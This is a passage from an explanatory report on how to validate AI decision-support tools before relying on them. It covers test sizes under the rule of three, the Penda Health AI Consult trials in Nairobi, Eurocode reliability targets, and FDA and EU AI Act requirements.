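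A comparable experiment could use the calculation that wrongly treats the 6 m beam's ends as fixed. One group of engineers would review the finished calculation. Another would first work out the supports and estimate the largest bending moment from the drawings, then compare their results with the calculation. The researchers would include correct calculations too, and count how many wrong designs each group approved and how many sound ones it rejected.

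The experiment should also include structures for which the usual estimate fails. Reviewers can catch an error by making an independent estimate only if that estimate is reasonably good. Half of the experts' predictions for the four-metre concrete beam were far too high. A reviewer who had made one of those predictions might have taken a similar overestimate from the software as confirmation.

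## What evidence would justify relying on such judgments

Human reviewers miss many of an AI system's errors, so a hospital or an engineering firm needs evidence about the system itself before relying on it. Errors on unusual cases barely affect an average score, so a high average isn't enough. Developers can collect better evidence in stages, from tests that can't harm anyone to a trial in daily use.

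### From a stated domain to daily use

The developer first states the domain of use in terms a user can check. For a drug interaction checker, this might be adults who aren't pregnant, take only tablets or capsules, and no more than ten, and have a recent kidney test on record. A pharmacist can then see that a patient who uses a steroid nasal spray is outside the domain. Structural codes already have such limits. *Eurocode*, a page from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that dams and nuclear installations may need rules beyond those in the European structural codes. Stating a domain doesn't prove that the system works inside it, and does little good if the software still accepts every case outside it.

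Next, the developer lists the hazards, meaning the ways a wrong answer could hurt someone. Many of these come from known errors, such as treating a gel as a tablet, advising a patient to stop a drug abruptly, or entering the wrong supports for a beam. The developer notes how serious each would be and who would be likely to notice it. The list can't include a hazard nobody has thought of. Before 1968, for example, a list for tall blocks of flats might well have left out a gas explosion.

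The hazards determine which unusual cases to test as separate groups. The developer should set the acceptable error rate for each group before the test, to avoid adjusting it to fit the results. For a model that predicts numbers, one group should lie beyond the range of the training data. Good results on these prepared cases don't show that the system can handle the gaps and contradictions in a real patient's record.

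Testing a system on old records and completed building projects can show whether its advice would have been sound, but not whether anyone would have followed it or been better off. Sautmann and Schwartz (2026) note in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* that evaluations of language models in health care typically look back at past cases, so much of the evidence there has this limitation.

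The developer can then run the system silently alongside existing practice, storing its output on live cases without showing it to the people making the decisions. A silent run shows how often the system would raise an alarm, how quickly it responds and what it does when information is missing, but not how people would react to the alarms. Someone also has to decide in advance what to do if the silent system detects a patient in danger.

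Researchers study how people react to the system by running a prospective trial, in which they randomly assign clinicians or patients to groups with or without it and compare the outcomes. Such trials provide the best evidence of benefit, but most are too small to detect rare harms, and the results may not hold in a hospital with different patients. Collapses are far too rare to count in a trial, so for structural design researchers would have to compare how many planted errors engineers find with and without the system.

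After release, the developer monitors errors and complaints, and repeats the earlier tests after any change to the model, the prompt, the drug database or the search tool. Retesting takes little work if the developer stores a set of unusual cases and keeps them out of the training data. A hospital that uses another company's model needs notice of each update to know when to retest. Monitoring can reveal hazards that nobody listed, but only after they have occurred and someone has reported them.

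### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a system makes no errors in a test of *n* cases. Its true error rate, *p*, may still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the chance that it gets all of them right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

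*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, a test of *n* cases with no errors puts the error rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 300 cases the limit is 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would pass all 300 without an error in only 4.9% of such tests. Zero misses in 206 patients, as in the NHS study, is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 1.5%.

The table shows how many cases a test needs to show that the error rate on unusual cases is below 1%. Even one error makes the test considerably longer.

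| Errors in the test | Unusual cases needed | Random cases needed if 2% are unusual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 24,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 775 | 39,000 |

A developer who deliberately collects unusual cases needs only 2% as many cases as one who samples at random. But each group of unusual cases needs its own 300, because finding no errors in cases of kidney failure is no evidence of how the system handles painkilling gels. Ten groups therefore require about 3,000 cases.

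The rule fails if the cases aren't independent. Testing a system on 30 patients ten times each produces 300 outputs, but if the system can handle those patients, the repeats add little evidence. The rule also fails if the developer corrects each error and repeats the same test until the system passes. The result also counts only the errors the scorer recognises.

### A language-model safety net in Nairobi

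Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has completed most of these steps for a tool called AI Consult. Its patients mainly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. The current version of AI Consult uses a language model, GPT-4o in the published studies, to check the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the officer has to acknowledge a red one before continuing.

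Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that Penda's own quality team audited 100 random cases from an earlier version of the tool. One case had too little information to judge, and the team rated none of the other 99 outputs as harmful. By the rule of three, the rate of harmful advice should have been below about 3%.

A later review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), found a much higher rate. A panel of doctors examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes. If 7.8% had also been the true rate during the audit, the chance of 99 clean outputs would have been about 1 in 3,000. Penda may have changed the tool between the two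 reviews, or the two teams may have judged harm differently. The tool also helped in 118 cases, where the final notes fully removed a risk present in the officer's first version.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinical officers at 15 clinics and ran it silently for the others. The paper's stated total is 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. Doctors who didn't know which group a visit belonged to rated the notes from 5,666 visits. The table covers the main period, which began in March. Its error rates are derived from the paper's relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

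| | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These are large benefits for a tool that leaves every decision to the officer. But UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, cautions that they may be inflated because the starting error rates were unusually high and diagnostic errors were measured in a non-standard way. Doctors who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, scoring 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

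The doctors judged only the notes, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect better record-keeping rather than better care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, chose the doctors and took part in the analysis.

A green signal didn't reliably mean that care was free of errors either. When the tool's last signal on treatment was green, the doctors found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits, compared with 68.1% when it was red. The error rate for the choice of tests was about the same whatever the colour.

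In the first month, officers who could see the red alerts left nearly as many unresolved as those who couldn't, a problem that a silent run can miss. The reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3%, which could easily be due to chance. Penda then made the software faster, coached the officers and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers who could see the alerts, but stayed at 40% in the silent group. The results for the main period therefore reflect the tool and the coaching together.

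During the silent run, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in which the system had raised several red alerts, hidden from the officer. Korom and colleagues think the alerts might have helped if the officer had seen them. In the group with the tool, an infant with low oxygen died early in the study, when red alerts didn't appear reliably on the screen.

The evidence on patients' health is much weaker than the evidence on errors. Penda had follow-up data for only 38.5% of visits in the tool group. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of these patients weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could be due to chance. Patients' own reports may also be a poor measure of care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

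### The randomised trial that followed

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a nearly identical tool at all 16 clinics from April to July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They followed almost all the patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose officer had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose officer didn't (2.0%).

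After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The estimated effect ranged from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. The tool improved the notes, including the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

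The trial's abstract describes the tool as safe, as does *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a news item from NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre involved in the work. Agweyu and colleagues are more careful in the paper's discussion, where they warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and that the lack of a difference isn't evidence of equal safety. They estimate that detecting modest differences in events such as deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

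Independent reviewers linked no serious event to the tool among its 4,693 patients. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,560, at 95% confidence. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the trial alone can't rule out about 250 serious events a year. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, and it assumes that reviewers would have recognised any harm the tool caused.

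The uncertainty is much greater for older patients. Only 64 patients in the tool group were over 55, so even if no errors occurred among them, the true error rate for that age group could be nearly 5%. Most patients were younger adults or children, and infections were the most common diagnosis. An 80-year-old on ten medicines would therefore be an unfamiliar case, even at the same clinics.

### Why engineers don't wait for 41,000 buildings

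Structural codes aim for failures so rare that counting them is hopeless. They express the target as a reliability index, *β*. JCSS's *Reliability*, a text from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, defines it as

*β* = −Φ⁻¹(*P*)

where *P* is the probability of failure and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. *P* is therefore the share of the curve that lies more than *β* standard deviations below the middle.

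Markova, Sousa and colleagues explain in *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes* that these European codes recommend a reliability index for each of three classes of structure, depending on the consequences of failure. For ordinary buildings the index is 3.8 over 50 years, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating this directly would require about 41,000 similar structures to stand for 50 years without a failure, and by then the design method would no longer be in use.

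Engineers calculate the probability of failure from things they can measure. Suppose the largest bending moment in a beam over 50 years averages 90 kNm, with a standard deviation of 15, and beams of this type can resist 185 kNm on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If both follow bell curves and are independent, the margin (resistance minus bending moment) averages 95 kNm, with a standard deviation of √(15² + 20²) = 25. The beam fails when the margin drops below zero, which is 95/25 = 3.8 standard deviations below the average.

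Laboratories can test thousands of steel samples, and weather stations have decades of wind records. Engineers then use mechanics to apply these measurements to a building that nobody has built before. Their reasoning can be wrong, as the American rule for deep concrete beams was, but they can examine each step and test the doubtful ones.

Engineers seldom calculate the index in daily work. A JRC report describes partial factors and more advanced probabilistic methods as two ways to deal with uncertainty. Partial factors increase the loads and reduce the material strengths in the calculation, so the finished design has a margin. *Scope of FprEN 1990*, a page from Italy's standards body, UNI, lists partial factors as the main method in the new edition of the basic Eurocode.

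The margin covers ordinary variation, but a wrong model of the structure can use up most of it. Suppose a language model treats the ends of the beam as fixed when they are free to rotate. The calculated moment then averages 60 kNm with a standard deviation of 10 kNm, and a beam that resists 145 kNm on average appears to have a reliability index of 3.8. In the real building the moment still averages 90 kNm, so the index is (145 − 90)/25 = 2.2 and the failure probability is 1.4%, about 190 times the target. *Reliability Requirements*, a text on risk-based design, states more generally that a calculated risk is a property of the analysis and its assumptions, not of the physical structure.

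Engineers use independent checks to catch this kind of mistake, and the same approach can make AI easier to validate. Suppose a firm wants fewer than 1 in 10,000 AI-assisted designs to contain an undetected dangerous error. Testing this directly would take 30,000 designs without such an error. But if the AI makes dangerous errors in less than 1% of designs, and an independent check misses less than 1% of those errors, the combined rate is below 1 in 10,000. Supporting each claim takes only about 300 cases without a failure, although confidence in the combined figure drops to about 90%.

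The shortcut works only if the check catches the AI's errors as reliably as it caught the errors in its own test. The 300 faulty designs used to test the check should therefore contain mistakes that AI systems really make. If an AI system outputs only a verdict that a structure is safe, with no calculation to examine, its developer can't use this shortcut and would have to rely on counting failures.

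Medicine has fewer physical laws to rely on than structural engineering, and no equation predicts how a frail patient will respond to ten drugs. Parts of the engineering approach still apply. For example, a fixed upper limit on starting doses of methadone would block a dangerous conversion whatever caused the error.

### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medical software counts as a medical device. Under its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, software falls outside the device rules if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing their judgment, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

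Drug interaction alerts for professionals can meet all four criteria. Software that gives recommendations to patients is a device, although FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some of it. Software for urgent decisions is also a device, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for its recommendations.

FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating the intended use and patients and describing the validation results, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable. The software should also flag missing or unexpected inputs. These recommendations cover several of the steps above, but they aren't binding, and FDA doesn't review software outside the device rules before it goes on sale. The exemption also depends on professionals being able to judge the advice themselves, but in the trials described earlier,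 doctors often accepted wrong advice.

FDA has recently loosened its approach. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that FDA issued the 6 January version of its guidance without asking for public comment, and that the FDA commissioner described it as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The next day, FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. The 29 January guidance still refers developers to the international version of the withdrawn document.

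The European Union's AI Act requires more of systems it classes as high-risk, but those duties don't apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The table combines dates from White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
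| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The duties include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy and a formal assessment of whether the system complies. The amendment also revises the requirements for monitoring after release, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. AI software that checks prescriptions could fall into the second group if it counts as a medical device, and European medical device rules apply to it in the meantime.

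The entry for critical infrastructure probably doesn't cover structural design software, such as a program that designs a house, because it mainly concerns systems that help to operate roads and utilities. The rules described earlier apply to the finished design and the engineer who signs it, whatever software they used. A building authority that follows these rules may therefore learn nothing about the software's error rate, but every design still has to meet the same requirements.

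### The cost of waiting for evidence

Strict validation can also do harm by keeping a useful tool from people who need it. Korom and colleagues estimate that using AI Consult for all of Penda's visits would prevent treatment errors in about 29,000 visits a year. If they are right, each month of further testing would leave about 2,400 visits with an avoidable error. It also seems unfair to hold the tool to a higher standard than the care it would improve. Existing practice never had to pass these tests, and the doctors found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool.

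This is a good argument against demanding proof of near-perfection, but the harm from waiting is less certain than the estimate suggests. The estimate is based on errors in notes, and the later trial couldn't establish that patients did any better. An average improvement can also hide harm to a small group. In the following hypothetical clinic, which sees 100,000 patients a year, the tool reduces the error rate from 5% to 4% for ordinary patients but raises it from 10% to 40% for the 2% who are unusual.

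| Errors per year | Existing practice | Tool for everyone | Tool for ordinary patients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients (98,000) | 4,900 | 3,920 | 3,920 |
| Unusual patients (2,000) | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| All patients | 5,100 | 4,720 | 4,120 |

Using the tool for everyone prevents 980 errors among ordinary patients but causes 600 more among unusual patients, for a net reduction of 380. Using it only for ordinary patients reduces errors by the full 980. The clinic can choose this second option only if someone has tested the tool separately on unusual patients and the staff can recognise them.

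Such a test can be quick. Among 30 unusual patients, whom this clinic sees in less than a week, we would expect the tool to make about 12 errors and existing practice about three. Showing an error rate below 1% would require 300 such patients, which would take the clinic about eight weeks. Only very rare harms take years to measure, and developers can keep looking for those after release.

Releasing a tool in stages further reduces the benefit that patients miss during testing. When Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its officers, their patients got any benefit immediately, and the other officers' patients provided the comparison. A tool can therefore often be released and properly tested at the same time, at least when professionals still make the decisions and the likely errors are reversible.

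There is less reason to rush AI into use in structural engineering. Codes already set very low target failure rates, so an AI system that approves ordinary designs would mainly save time and money. A system that only looks for mistakes the engineer has missed could make buildings safer, and it needs less evidence before use. If it overlooks a mistake, the design is no worse than before, unless the engineer checked less carefully because they were relying on the system.
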